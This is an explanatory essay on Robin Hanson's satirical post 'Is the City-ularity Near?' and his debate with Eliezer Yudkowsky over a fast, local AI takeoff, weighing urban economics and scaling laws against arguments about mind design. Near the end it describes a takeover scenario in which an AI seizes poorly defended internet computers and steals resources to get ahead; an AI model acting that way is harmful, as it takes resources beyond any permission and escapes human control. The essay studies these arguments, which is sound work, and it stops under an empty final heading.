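# Robin Hanson's "Is the City-ularity Near?" and the argument against a local AI takeoff

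## What the post says and the debate it joined

*Is The City-ularity Near?* is a short satirical blog post that the economist Robin Hanson published on 9 February 2010. He imagines a group of geniuses who discover a deep theory of cities, use it to build a perfect city, grow enormously rich and conquer the world. Nobody believes in this danger, Hanson writes, because a city works well when many details are right, and no flash of insight supplies them all at once. He thinks the same is true of minds, so he doubts that anyone will leap ahead by designing a vastly better artificial mind from scratch. The title plays on "the singularity", a common name for the moment when machine intelligence starts to surpass human intelligence by a rapidly growing margin.

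The post continued an argument Hanson had been having with Eliezer Yudkowsky since 2008. Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to his university profile, *Robin D. Hanson*. Yudkowsky is an AI researcher who, according to the EA Forum, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on making advanced AI safe. In 2008 both men wrote for Overcoming Bias, then a group blog about systematic errors in thinking. They answered each other there through November and December, often daily, and James Miller and Carl Shulman contributed guest posts. They debated again in person in June 2011. Two years later Yudkowsky's institute published the posts, selected comments and a transcript of the live debate as a free e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* by Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013).

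Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on several points, according to Kaj Sotala's summary in the book: machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, its impact would be almost without precedent, and some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. A writer at Econlib (2013), announcing the e-book, sided with Hanson on gradual and decentralized progress but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. Hanson expected machine intelligence to come first from brain emulation, meaning a digital copy of a particular human brain, while Yudkowsky expected it to come from AI that programmers write directly. They disagreed most about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Sotala puts Hanson's probability below 1% and Yudkowsky's above 10%.

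### Fast and local

Yudkowsky called that scenario "foom". He defined the term in "Recursive Self-Improvement", a post of 1 December 2008, where he predicted that AI would at some point make a fast, local jump in capability. "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "Foom" meant that the AI becomes far smarter than anything else around and can quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. "Local" meant that this happens within one project or system, which outpaces the rest of the world. The jump comes from recursive self-improvement, in which the AI improves its own methods of thinking, including those it uses to find improvements.

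An intelligence explosion, in which smarter systems make better improvements to AI and growth runs away, does not have to be local, since thousands of firms could share in it. Yudkowsky remarked in the same post that most critics of foom object to the speed, but "Robin Hanson objected to the 'local' part." That description is fair, because Hanson's own forecasts, which he drew from the history of economic growth, were startling. Yudkowsky, replying to them in June 2008, took them to mean an economy that doubles every month.

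Speed did trouble Hanson, mainly because of its effect on rivals. In "Stuck In Throat", from 30 November 2008, he called the growth rate the hardest part of Yudkowsky's story to believe, and explained that the key issues arise because the jump would take so much less time than other teams need to react. Ten days later he calculated that to go from unimportant to world-conquering in about a week, an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings, one about every three hours. Yudkowsky thought the figure too high. He pictured some years of work up to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth up to molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), and more after that. He added the next day that his argument would still hold if the foom lasted two years.

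### A post from 2010 among posts from 2008

Readers of Hanson and Yudkowsky's book can easily mistake the city post for part of the original exchange. It appears as chapter 32, between Hanson's "I Heart Cyc" and Yudkowsky's "Recursive Self-Improvement", both from 1 December 2008. "Recursive Self-Improvement" therefore looks like Yudkowsky's answer to the joke about cities, although it is fourteen months older. The city post's date, 9 February 2010, appears only under the chapter title, and the LessWrong Wiki's list of the debate's posts puts it in the same place with no date. The book also departs from chronological order elsewhere, since two of its early chapters date from June 2008. When readers on the forum LessWrong later worked through the old posts in order, they went straight from "I Heart Cyc" to Yudkowsky's next post, as the rerun of *Recursive Self-Improvement* shows.

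The editors presumably decided by subject. "I Heart Cyc" defends Douglas Lenat, who built a self-improving program called Eurisko in the 1980s. Lenat concluded from it that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, so he started a new project, Cyc, to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson found this plausible and reasoned that if architecture (the overall plan of a mind, rather than the knowledge and detail it holds) matters less than people think, a sudden takeoff through better architecture is less likely. The city post makes much the same point without computer science.

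The book also changed some of the wording. On the blog, Hanson's last paragraph begins with his doubts about a "blank-slate AI mind-design singularity"; the book replaces "singularity" with "intelligence explosion". The argument is the same, but the change removes the word that the title puns on. The book also changes the land area in the opening paragraph from 2,750 to 2,770 square miles.

### From land prices to super-slaves

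Hanson opens the post by reporting that the land in and around New York, excluding buildings, was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002 and $28 trillion in 2006. He estimates that New York property made up over 30% of the value of all real estate in developed countries in 2002. He signals that the figures are rough ("Whatever the exact number"), but uses them to show that a city like New York is enormously valuable and that this value comes from agglomeration, the gain in value and productivity that people and firms get from being near each other. People pay to be in New York because they expect to meet other people there and profit from it. Earth has 72,000 other squares of land fifty miles on a side, and anyone who could create the same expectation in one of them could sell the land for trillions.

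The existing city's design looks easy to improve on, since most of New York's organization dates from the age of horses and typewriters. Hanson adds that nobody deeply understands that organization or why it succeeds; different people know different pieces, mostly from crude experience. In December 2008, Yudkowsky had similarly described the human brain as a haphazard thing that "idiot evolution" had thrown together. Hanson grants the equivalent about cities before he makes any jokes, so he does not dispute that much better designs exist.

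The post then turns to satire, in which "super-duper smarties" wrinkle their brows until a deep mathematical theory of cities pops out, and they apply it to a city of flying Segways, gene-modified pigeons and super-fluffy cupcakes. The scene represents the flash of insight in the foom story. In "Stuck In Throat", Hanson had summarized Yudkowsky's position as expecting success to come from hard, math-like thinking and the deep insights it yields into better architectures.

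The next step is a "grand spiral of bigger gains", in which each improvement makes the city more attractive and so raises the payoff from the next improvement. This mirrors the self-reinforcing growth of an AI, which in Hanson's earlier paraphrase, "AI Go Foom", is slow while the machine is dumb and speeds up as it gets smarter. The city's founders then use their lead to find better theories, which give them better designs and more trillions. This second loop is closer to recursive self-improvement, because the founders' ability to design improves along with the city.

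With the money they build a "super-designed war machine" and enslave everyone. The takeover is the broadest joke and the one that least resembles Yudkowsky's story, in which the AI rather than humans does the designing and conquering, possibly for ends that nobody chose.

Hanson's last joke is that the most important cause in the world must surely be to make sure that "we, the friendly freedom fighters", find the theory first. The target is Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's project of building a machine with carefully chosen aims before someone else builds one without them. In 2008 Hanson had agreed that if a foom were coming and nobody could stop other people's attempts, trying to be first with a friendly AI was the only reasonable strategy, but he did not accept the premises. He also disliked the mood. In "Total Tech Wars", from 29 November 2008, he had warned that people can frame any big technology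 as a war against "them", and that a total war exists as soon as a substantial group believes in it. Yudkowsky protested that he would never have used such a combative phrase, and that "winner take all" described the technology, not anybody's intentions.

Hanson then stops joking and answers his own question, "Well, no, it isn't." He argues that we don't believe in a city-ularity because we don't believe the theory it starts from. Cities work well mostly through "getting lots of details right". New technology allows better cities, but it arrives gradually, so no city suddenly becomes far better than the rest. Every change has a cost that someone must weigh against an uncertain benefit. Building on empty land may make changes cheaper, but that only helps a planner who already knows which changes are good.

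One paragraph of the post applies this argument to AI. Hanson concedes that a theory that brought vast gains in mental efficiency all at once would change matters, "but there isn't" one. He argues that minds are large structures whose parts depend on each other as intricately as the citizens of a city do. Both improve best in small steps, because "you just never know enough to manage a vast redesign" of something so interdependent. He objects to blank-slate design, in which a whole system is planned anew from theory, but he readily allows for AI that gets steadily better.

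Hanson's argument rests on a claim about design, not on the historical record, so finding a city that had conquered the world would not refute it. Evidence that a few big ideas account for most of what makes a city, or a mind, work well would weaken it. Hanson offers no evidence either way about minds and relies on the comparison with cities instead. Whether that comparison supports his conclusion depends on how closely minds resemble cities and on whether Yudkowsky is right that a mind able to rewrite itself is a different sort of thing.

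The final paragraph also never mentions a lone project. Getting from "minds improve gradually" to "no single team will leap ahead" requires a principle Hanson had stated in "Friendliness Factors" on 16 November 2008, where he listed things that make the best competitor much better than the others. Under "lumpy design", he said that the more quality depends on a few crucial choices, relative to many small ones, the more competitors will differ. Lumpy innovation therefore favors a runaway leader, but if good cities and good minds consist of thousands of small choices, a leader's advantage should stay modest. The list also includes leaks of information between rivals, differences in their resources and the advantage that earlier wins give in later rounds, and Hanson doesn't discuss most of these in the city post.

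### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson made his argument from history in other posts. On 12 November 2008, in "Fund UberTool?", he asked his readers to imagine being venture capitalists. Tools help improve other tools, sometimes in a circle where A improves B, B improves C, and C improves A. When the circle is short and the help is strong, the whole set improves quickly for a while. Hanson wrote that these bursts of improvement usually fade, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. In his scenario, a company called UberTool asks for money. It has picked a promising set of tools and plans to keep its main improvements private until its costs are so low that it can burst out and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

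Yudkowsky answered in a comment that UberTool would need an innovation on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and he thought even farming was too small a benchmark. If an innovation looked much larger than farming, he saw no reason to expect its impact to be smaller than farming's. He would distrust UberTool if its founders talked about discounted cash flows, because they would not be acting like people who believed their own plan.

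The next day Hanson offered a real candidate. Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse, had proposed in 1962 to use computers to make people better at intellectual work, including improving computers. He led a skilled team on that plan for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Hanson thought it hard to imagine better conditions for a takeoff. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, his team dispersed, and the project "didn't come remotely close to displacing much of anything". The tools did not even seem to have made the team radically more productive at improving them. Hanson doubted that traveling through time to see modern software would have helped much, because tools need thousands of small insights on top of the few key ones, and those usually come from a large community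 of builders and users. He asked why, if the UberTool plan is unreasonable for a human team, it would be reasonable for a team of AI minds.

Yudkowsky's full reply, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", came on 26 November. He agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but for a different reason. A word processor helps with typing, but the hard part of writing happens in brain circuits that no software of the time could affect. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the labor lay in fighting the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would shrink to 2%. Yudkowsky compared this with a nuclear chain reaction, where k is the number of new neutrons that each neutron sets free. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1, and he argued that Engelbart's k was far below 1.

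Engelbart's team was also small. Yudkowsky imagined a 50% productivity gain that leads to a further 10% and then 1%. Together, these gains make a team about 1.7 times as productive, which is too little to compete with a world that has a thousand times as many brains. And a firm that creates only 1% of the progress it uses gains only 0.5% overall if it becomes 50% better at creating progress. Yudkowsky noted that the mouse did eventually spread around the world, but as part of ordinary economic growth. Things would be different if the tool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the thinking that outsiders now do.

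These percentages are illustrations rather than measurements. Both explanations predict Engelbart's failure, so his case is a poor test of them. Hanson blames the thousands of small insights that one team could not supply, while Yudkowsky blames the human brains that the team could not improve. Their predictions differ only for a machine that can do the inventing itself. Yudkowsky expects such a machine to escape Engelbart's limits, while Hanson expects it to still need the small insights and to get most of them from others.

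Hanson restated the historical case in "Foom Debate, Again" in February 2013. He wrote that growth had jumped suddenly and lastingly three times in the last few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and that the gains had spread more equally each time. He called this a useful but weak guide to the next jump. He was replying to Yudkowsky's complaint about "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the precedent it likes and refuses to leave it. Hanson answered that some comparisons are more trustworthy than others because a community of researchers has tried them out on real problems, and he preferred those of growth economics for a growing AI. Cities, which economists and planners have long studied, are another comparison of this kind.

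## Whether cities work as the post says

### The price of New York's land

Hanson calculated his two values for New York's land from average sale prices in *The Price of Land in the New York Metropolitan Area* (Haughwout, Orr and Bedoll, 2008), a short study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Land sold for an average of $71.95 per square foot in 2002 and $366.08 in the first half of 2006. Hanson multiplied these prices by 2,750 square miles, or about 77 billion square feet, which gives $5.5 trillion and $28 trillion.

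This treats the whole area as if it were as expensive as the plots that sold, which clustered in the densest places. Of the 6,186 sales in the study, 2,262 were in four boroughs of New York City that cover less than a tenth of the area's 2,750 square miles. Prices fall steeply outside the center: a plot five miles from the Empire State Building costs about twice as much as a similar one ten miles away. Haughwout and colleagues also warned that the yearly averages don't account for the kind of land sold. If more of the plots sold are already graded and paved, the average rises even though no plot has gained value. The raw average rose almost eightfold between 1999 and 2006. After correcting for such differences, Haughwout and colleagues found that the price of residential land had risen a little more than fivefold and that of commercial and industrial land had more than doubled.

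Albouy, Ehrlich and Shin (2018), in *Metropolitan Land Values*, avoided the problem by estimating how the price of land falls with distance from the center of each American metropolitan area, then adding up the value of every neighborhood. They valued New York's 749 square miles of built-up land at $2.5 trillion on average over 2005 to 2010. A simple average of the New York sales came to $26.1 million per acre, while their estimate was $5.3 million, about a fifth as much. Their New York figure excludes New Jersey, but adding Jersey City and the Bergen-Passaic area raises the total to only $2.9 trillion. They valued all urban land in the United States at $30.4 trillion in 2006, and Hanson's figure for the New York area alone is nearly as large.

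The claim that New York made up "over 30%" of developed countries' real estate has further problems. Hanson tripled the 2002 land value of $5.5 trillion, because land makes up about a third of real estate value on average, and divided by *The Economist*'s figure of $62 trillion. That gives about 27%, and the share passes 30% only after scaling up for the fifth of the area that Hanson guessed was missing. Tripling also overstates New York's total, because land makes up more than a third of a property's value where land is very expensive. If the 2002 land value is too high by the same factor of five that Albouy and colleagues found for a simple average, the share drops to around 5%.

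The corrected figures still support Hanson's main point, that proximity to other people makes land extremely valuable. In 2000, buyers paid $345 million for 3.4 acres at Columbus Circle and quickly demolished the convention center on it, so they were paying for the location. Albouy and colleagues estimated that land in the middle of New York was worth $123 million per acre, 22 times as much as land ten miles out. Land can be expensive for other reasons too. Honolulu ranks third in their estimates, helped by its beaches and climate, but scenery does not explain land prices in Midtown Manhattan. Anyone who could recreate New York's attraction on an empty square of land would still stand to make a couple of trillion dollars, which is enough for Hanson's story.

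### The spiral and its brakes

The "grand spiral" in *Is The City-ularity Near?* exaggerates a real process. In a large city, firms and workers share facilities, find better matches and learn from each other. These benefits attract more firms and workers, which increases the benefits further. But the gains are modest. In *The benefits and costs of agglomeration*, Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias (2024) compared American metropolitan areas in 2020 and found that average wages were about 4% higher in a city twice as large. At that rate, average wages would be about 50% higher in a city a thousand times as large. Even this may overstate the effect of size, because productive people may prefer to move to large cities.

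Growth also makes a city more expensive to live and work in. The economist Vernon Henderson modeled a circular city where everyone commutes to the center. If density stays the same, the city's area grows in proportion to its population, so the typical trip lengthens with the square root of the population and total commuting distance grows with the population to the power of 1.5. If output per worker rises more slowly than the square root of the population, commuting eventually cancels the gains from further growth.

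Sarkar (2026), in *Superlinear cities, finite limits*, generalizes this model. A city's total benefits grow as population to the power β and its total costs as population to the power γ. Both exponents are above 1, so doubling the population more than doubles each. If γ is larger than β, net benefit per head peaks at some population, total net benefit peaks at a larger one, and costs cancel the benefits at a still larger one. In Sarkar's illustration, with β at 1.15 and γ at 1.90, total net benefit peaks at 5.6 times the population that maximizes net benefit per head, and falls to zero at 10.9 times that population. The benefits never slow down in this model, yet enlarging the city eventually stops being worthwhile.

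Sarkar's data offer some support for the assumption that costs grow faster. Across 102 Australian urban areas, employees' total income grew with an exponent of 1.045 and total commuting distance with one of 1.153. Rents had an exponent of 1.068, too close to income's to be sure of a difference. Kilometers and dollars are not directly comparable, so Sarkar presents the city sizes derived from such pairs as illustrations rather than estimates of the best size. Rent is also an odd kind of cost, since landlords gain what tenants pay. The founders in Hanson's satire sell the land themselves and would profit from high prices, but those prices would still deter later newcomers.

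A new city also starts out empty, a problem New York no longer has. The first firm to leave for a better-designed city gives up its customers, suppliers and pool of workers for a place that has none of them. The founders would have to pay early arrivals to come, or persuade a great many people to move at once. Other cities could adopt the best ideas while the founders were still selling plots, because a city's layout and transport are easy to see.

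In *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize*, Musso, Rybski and colleagues (2025) studied how these forces balance out over time, using city populations in 99 countries from 1975 to 2025 and in the United States from 1850 to 2020. While a country is still urbanizing, its large cities grow faster than its small ones, as the spiral implies, but the difference later fades. Cities of more than a million people grew 7.3% faster than the national average in less urbanized countries, but only at the average rate in more urbanized ones. Congestion, housing costs and the spread of business to other places may all contribute to this change, though the study does not separate them from other causes, such as slower migration from the countryside. It also measures population rather than wealth, and a city can grow richer relative to others without gaining people.

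New technology can weaken these limits. In *A City Is A Village Of Villages*, Hanson puts the typical size of a community at about thirty people among foragers, a thousand in the farming era and a million in the industrial era. He speculates that brain emulations could live in communities of a trillion, partly because they could visit each other in virtual reality without travel congestion. In the past, though, larger communities appeared in many places, not just in one city.

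### Looking for a theory of cities

When Hanson wrote that nobody deeply understood New York's organization, some researchers were already looking for general laws of cities. Almost three years before the post, Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues published *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), which used data on hundreds of cities in the United States, Europe and China. They fitted the data to the formula Y = Y₀N^β, where N is a city's population, Y is a total such as all the wages earned there, and Y₀ is a constant.

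For basic individual needs, such as housing and jobs, β was about 1, so these grow in proportion to population. For infrastructure it was about 0.8, so a city twice as large needs less than twice as many gas stations. For wealth and invention it was above 1: 1.12 for American wages, 1.15 for Chinese economic output and 1.27 for American patents. It was also above 1 for serious crime, at 1.16. If β is 1.15, doubling a city's population multiplies its output by 2^1.15, or about 2.22, which is about 11% more per person.

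Bettencourt and colleagues then worked out what this would mean for growth. Suppose that a city spends its resources on maintaining its residents, at a cost R for each, and on adding new ones, at a cost E for each. Then Y = RN + E(dN/dt), where dN/dt is the rate at which the population grows. Rearranging gives:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

If β is below 1, maintenance gradually uses up the resources and the population levels off. If β is exactly 1, a city with resources to spare grows exponentially. If β is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. Ignoring maintenance, with β at 1.15 each doubling takes about 90% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take only about ten times as long as the first, so the population becomes infinite on a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and a scientific journal had thus already published a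 serious version of something very like Hanson's joke.

Bettencourt and colleagues did not expect any city to reach that point. Resources would run out first, and a city that carried on unchanged would stagnate and then collapse. To keep growing, it needs a major innovation that resets the equation with new values and starts another cycle. The cycles get shorter as the city gets larger, so the innovations have to come faster. For a large city, the equation gives cycles of a few decades. The researchers saw signs of this shortening in New York's history, where bursts of accelerating population growth became briefer.

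The singularity depends on strong assumptions. One is that maintenance costs the same per person in a city of any size. If costs rise faster than benefits, as in Sarkar's model, growth stops at a finite population. Another is that the formula holds for cities far larger than any that exist, and later work has raised doubts about how well it holds for existing cities.

Shalizi (2011), in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, reanalyzed the American data on economic output. Large cities produce more in total mainly because they have more people. The formula accounts for 96% of the variation in cities' total output, but Shalizi calculated that the figure would still be 94% if output per head had nothing to do with city size. Population accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in output per head. A curve on which output per head eventually levels off fits as well as the original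 formula, and if it does level off, there is no finite-time singularity.

Shalizi also controlled for the share of each city's output that came from information and communication technology, finance, professional and technical services, and company management. City size then made no detectable difference. This suggests that a city's mix of industries matters more than its population as such. Size could still be important, since specialists in these fields may need a large city to find enough customers.

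The exponent also depends on where researchers draw a city's boundaries. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2015), Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues used population density and commuting to divide England and Wales into cities in more than 20,000 ways. Most quantities, including total income, grew roughly in proportion to population however they drew the boundaries. Patents grew faster than population when the researchers included every city above 10,000 people, but not clearly when they included only those above 50,000. Results also vary by country. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) reports exponents above 1 for income in Australian cities and economic output in Brazilian ones, but finds German output compatible with an exponent of 1. The result also depends on the choice of statistical model, according to *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (2016).

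Another objection is that the growth equation takes an exponent from a comparison of many cities and uses it to predict how one city will grow. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026) show in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* that the exponent for a single city over time can be very different. Comparing 363 American metropolitan areas in a single year gives an exponent of about 1.13 for wages. Following each area from 1969 to 2015 gives an average between 4 and 5, presumably in large part because wages rose everywhere for reasons unrelated to local population. The land area of individual cities grows roughly in proportion to their population, but comparing cities with each other gives an exponent of only 0.5 to 0.7.

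Eight months after Hanson's post, Bettencourt and West (2010) made the much bolder claim, in *A unified theory of urban living*, that size largely determines what a city is like, while "history, geography and design have secondary roles". Even if they were right, Hanson's geniuses could do little with the theory. It relates a city's output to its size, so a founder could only use it by trying to attract more people, which ambitious mayors already want to do. Hanson was right that nobody has yet found a theory from which to design a vastly better city.

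His other claim, that cities work well because of many details, is harder to check. City size leaves much of the variation unexplained, which fits the claim, but Shalizi could predict much of that remaining variation from just four industries. Still, a thriving financial industry is itself the result of countless decisions, so a planner cannot simply add one to a city.

### Building a city from nothing

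Planned cities offer a more direct test. Songdo, in South Korea, came up in the comments under Hanson's post as evidence that developers can raise the money for a new city but don't know how to make it dramatically better. Developers built Songdo from the early 2000s on land reclaimed from the sea at Incheon, and fitted it with sensors and pipes that suck household waste out of buildings. By 2023 it had about 200,000 residents, several university campuses and a cluster of biotechnology companies. It is a success by ordinary standards, helped by being part of the Seoul region of some 26 million people, but its technology has not given it a runaway lead over its neighbors.

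The Line, in Saudi Arabia, is much closer to the blank-slate city of the satire. The 2022 design has nine million people living without cars between two mirrored walls 170 kilometers long and 500 meters high. By 2024 the planners had reportedly cut the section due by 2030 to 2.4 kilometers, and the number of residents expected by then from 1.5 million to fewer than 300,000. In September 2025 the Saudi sovereign wealth fund reportedly suspended construction. The Line's troubles are better evidence about cost and engineering than about how well people would live there, since nobody has lived there yet. Still, they illustrate Hanson's warning about building on empty land. An ordinary city can try one unusual building without building more like it, but The Line's planners committed the whole city to an unusual shape from the start.

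Shenzhen is a harder case for Hanson. When China made it a special economic zone in 1980, the area had about 330,000 people. The 2020 census counted 17.6 million, so the population had doubled about every seven years. The decisive change was in the rules, though planners also laid out roads and districts. Foreign companies could invest there, taxes were low, employers could hire workers on contracts, and from 1987 the city sold rights to use land. A few big decisions therefore made an enormous difference, which looks more like lumpy innovation than getting thousands of details right.

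But those decisions worked by letting millions of migrants, factory owners and traders make their own, and many of them brought money and know-how from Hong Kong, just across the border. Location mattered, because China set up zones in Zhuhai, Shantou and Xiamen at about the same time and none of them grew into a comparable city. Shenzhen also had to share its advantage, because the government opened fourteen more coastal cities to foreign investment in 1984 and much of the country later adopted similar rules.

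## Whether minds are like cities: the argument, the objections and the replies

With its missing steps filled in, the argument of *Is The City-ularity Near?* is that most of the value of a city or a mind lies in many interdependent details. No compact theory supplies these details, so a design from scratch will get too many of them wrong. A project that instead improves its AI step by step will stay close to its rivals, because they are taking small steps too.

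The argument has two conclusions, one about designing minds from scratch and the other about how far one team can get ahead. An unsigned reply in the comments on Overcoming Bias, very much in Hanson's style, calls these "two distinct issues" and expresses related doubts about each. Either conclusion could be true without the other. Everyone might copy a successful from-scratch design within a month, and a team that took only small steps might still pull far ahead by taking them faster.

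### A small lead and a failed redesign

A team's lead over its rivals depends on how much each insight adds. Suppose, for illustration, that a thousand improvements each make an AI 0.5% more capable, and that their effects multiply. Together they make the AI about 147 times as capable (1.005^1000). A team that knows everything its rivals know, plus 20 improvements that it keeps secret, is about 10% ahead (1.005^20 ≈ 1.10). If a single insight supplied the whole gain, a team that alone had it would be about 147 times as capable as its rivals.

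A team with secret insights might have only a small overall advantage if its rivals have secrets too. In his 2011 debate with Yudkowsky at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, Hanson gave the example of a team with thirty insights that others lack, while the others have thirty that it lacks, according to the transcript the two published.

Invented numbers can also illustrate the case against blank-slate design. Suppose a redesign makes 50 untested changes, each is 90% likely to be right, and one mistake ruins the whole. The probability that all 50 work is 0.9^50, or about 1 in 200. A designer who makes the same changes one at a time can undo the five or so that fail and keep the rest. The result depends heavily on how good the designer's theory is. If each change were 99% likely to be right, the complete redesign would work about three times in five.

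The calculation of the lead treats the improvements as independent, but Hanson's argument depends on the parts of a mind being interdependent. In a tightly connected system, the last missing part may add far more than 0.5%. Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2011 with his phone number, pointing out that a caller who gets 90% of the digits right still doesn't reach him.

Hanson accepted that such thresholds exist for brain emulation. An emulation that is almost right is useless, but one that works is as capable as a person. If computers were already cheap when the first team succeeded, that team could run many fast copies and gain a dangerous lead, though he thought computing would probably still be expensive then. Hanson's city post mentions only that interdependence makes a complete redesign harder but, as with emulation, interdependence can also make the final piece more valuable to whoever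 finds it first.

### How much architecture matters

The book contains no comment by Yudkowsky on the city post, but he answered the comparison with New York when Hanson raised it with him in 2011. Hanson described the brain as a vast pool of resources, like New York, rather than one or two clever algorithms. He imagined someone clearing a spot in the desert for a city with better roads, subways and pipes, and predicted that few people would come. He argued that a city's architecture matters, but much less than having lots of people who do lots of specific things.

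Yudkowsky replied that the brain is simpler than that. The human genome takes up about 750 megabytes, at least 90% of which he thought was junk, and it has only about thirty thousand genes for the whole body. He considered the brain less complicated than Windows Vista, though much better at using its complexity. He guessed that AI needed about ten more insights the size of Judea Pearl's work on causality. He based this number on a comparison of what cognitive science had and had not explained, and admitted that such an impression is hard to argue for.

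His figures don't come close to ten. A tenth of 750 megabytes is 75 million bytes, which leaves room for many thousands of details that evolution tuned one by one. But the genome shows that a fairly compact recipe for a learner exists, and nobody has found anything like it for a city. The genome doesn't include what a person learns after birth, which Hanson counted as part of what makes a mind powerful. He also believed that those who know more learn faster.

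This was the attraction of Cyc, Lenat's database of common-sense knowledge. Yudkowsky thought that nearly all of Cyc's knowledge was fake. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a meaningless symbol and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, while Cyc could perhaps still do some counting and simple logic. Hanson objected that people would also lose the ability to converse if random symbols replaced every word they spoke or heard. That is a fair objection to the test, but it doesn't show that Cyc understood anything.

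Cyc's record was more awkward for Hanson. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2011 that a large store of knowledge was supposed to make Cyc take off, and it hadn't. Hanson answered that nobody knew how much knowledge was enough, which defends his theory but makes it hard to test. His 2008 prediction was more testable: he expected AIs to be able to use Cyc long before they could use ordinary human writing. A commenter on Overcoming Bias questioned that assumption, and was right to do so, because language models have since learned from ordinary writing without Cyc.

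Yudkowsky's favorite evidence for the importance of architecture was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA and have almost exactly the same brain areas, and he argued that evolution had too little time to build complex new machinery in the five million years since the two lines split. Yet humans do science and chimpanzees don't, even when people raise them, so a few modest changes to a brain can make an enormous difference.

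Hanson attributed the difference between humans and chimpanzees mainly to culture, because language let humans share and accumulate insights. He argued that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, so a small change in the brain could have tipped our ancestors over a threshold. He added that whatever first set humans apart did not immediately let them support a larger population, but only made their ability to do so grow faster. He also thought chimpanzees could do plenty of simple jobs if they were willing to take orders. That is true, but it doesn't explain why no chimpanzee does science.

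On either account, a small change came first and many details followed. Shenzhen has a similar history, since a few new rules let millions of people work out the details. Hanson can accept all this and still ask how many more such changes remain. His opponents need a series of them, or one powerful enough to make up for everything the rest of the world already knows. Yudkowsky thought one or two might be enough. He argued that Hanson could be right only if learning had no "master trick", and he gave science as an example of such a trick because a single method had worked in field after field.

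They also disagreed about what IQ tests show. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, which Yudkowsky took as weak evidence that intelligence is one thing. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias in 2014 that the pattern would appear even if the brain consisted of many independently varying modules, because most tasks use many modules at once. Suppose, for example, that each task draws equally on a random 500 of 1,000 modules. Two tasks then share about 250 modules, and people's scores on them correlate at about 0.5 without any general factor in the brain. The correlation is therefore not enough to show whether intelligence has a single source.

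Hanson widened the comparison in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), which is mostly about a future society of brain emulations. He argues there that brains resemble "ecosystems, bacteria, cities, and economies", all very complex systems where architecture matters less than "a mass of capable detail" (excerpted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). This is one of fifteen arguments against a local explosion in a single paragraph, and Hanson cites no research specifically for it. A reader complained that Hanson's citations often support much weaker claims than the ones he makes, and Muehlhauser agreed.

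### Better odds and more tries

A designer who faces odds of one in 200 can try to improve them or try more often. Insight, as Yudkowsky used the term, improves the odds. He described invention as a search through a huge space of possible designs. An insight is knowledge about the structure of that space that lets a designer skip most of the search, as calculus did for a wide range of problems in physics. Evolution has no insight, so it only tests designs close to the ones it already has.

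He noted that a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while evolution needs millions of years for a complex new design. This is a good answer to the view that interdependent systems can only improve in small steps, but Hanson makes the narrower claim that nobody knows enough to redesign a *mind*. The programming example is a useful precedent only if people can come to understand minds as well as they understand programs.

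The most detailed objection under the city post is about the number of tries. A commenter whom the reply addresses as Karl wrote that a new city requires people to move millions of tons of matter and that a mistake wastes enormous wealth, so even planners with good ideas have to proceed gradually. An AI requires moving very little matter, which allows much bolder steps. Nobody would build 200 cities to get one that works, but a programmer might well run 200 versions of a program. In the invented example, the chance that at least one works is about 64%.

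Karl saw two more differences. Moving is expensive, so even a much better New York would fill up slowly. And people may think better in a great city, but not so much better than everyone else that they can quickly design an even greater one. He concluded that cities lack the "cheap, strongly self-reinforcing replication" that makes AI dangerous.

The reply was that a better AI design is also worthless by itself. Someone has to embody it in hardware, and many others have to use it to solve their problems. That is true, but adopting a new AI design is much easier than moving to a new city. Existing computers can run a new program, and people can try it without leaving their homes, jobs and friends. A better reply would have been that a designer also has to recognize the one good version among the 200. That is easy with chess programs, which can play against each other, but much harder with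 minds that are supposed to be good at almost everything.

Another commenter thought that the need to attract millions of people made the comparison "not too useful", because readers can't easily separate that need from their intuitions about cities. This is a serious problem for the satire, because it makes the argument about details seem stronger than it is. A city that conquers the world is funny partly because so many people would have to move there, which has nothing to do with whether good design consists of many details.

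Easy copying also creates opportunities for theft. Yudkowsky expected that an AI might take over poorly defended computers on the internet and use them to think more, which a city can't do with its neighbors' streets. Hanson included this possibility in *The Age of Em*, where the AI in the explosion scenario gets ahead by stealing resources, innovating, or both. He replied that the AI would have to become better at this than the entire rest of the world, which would include other AIs and would be trying to protect itself. Thieves can also copy the leading AI, so easy copying may shorten a lead as well as lengthen it.

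### A mind that rewrites itself

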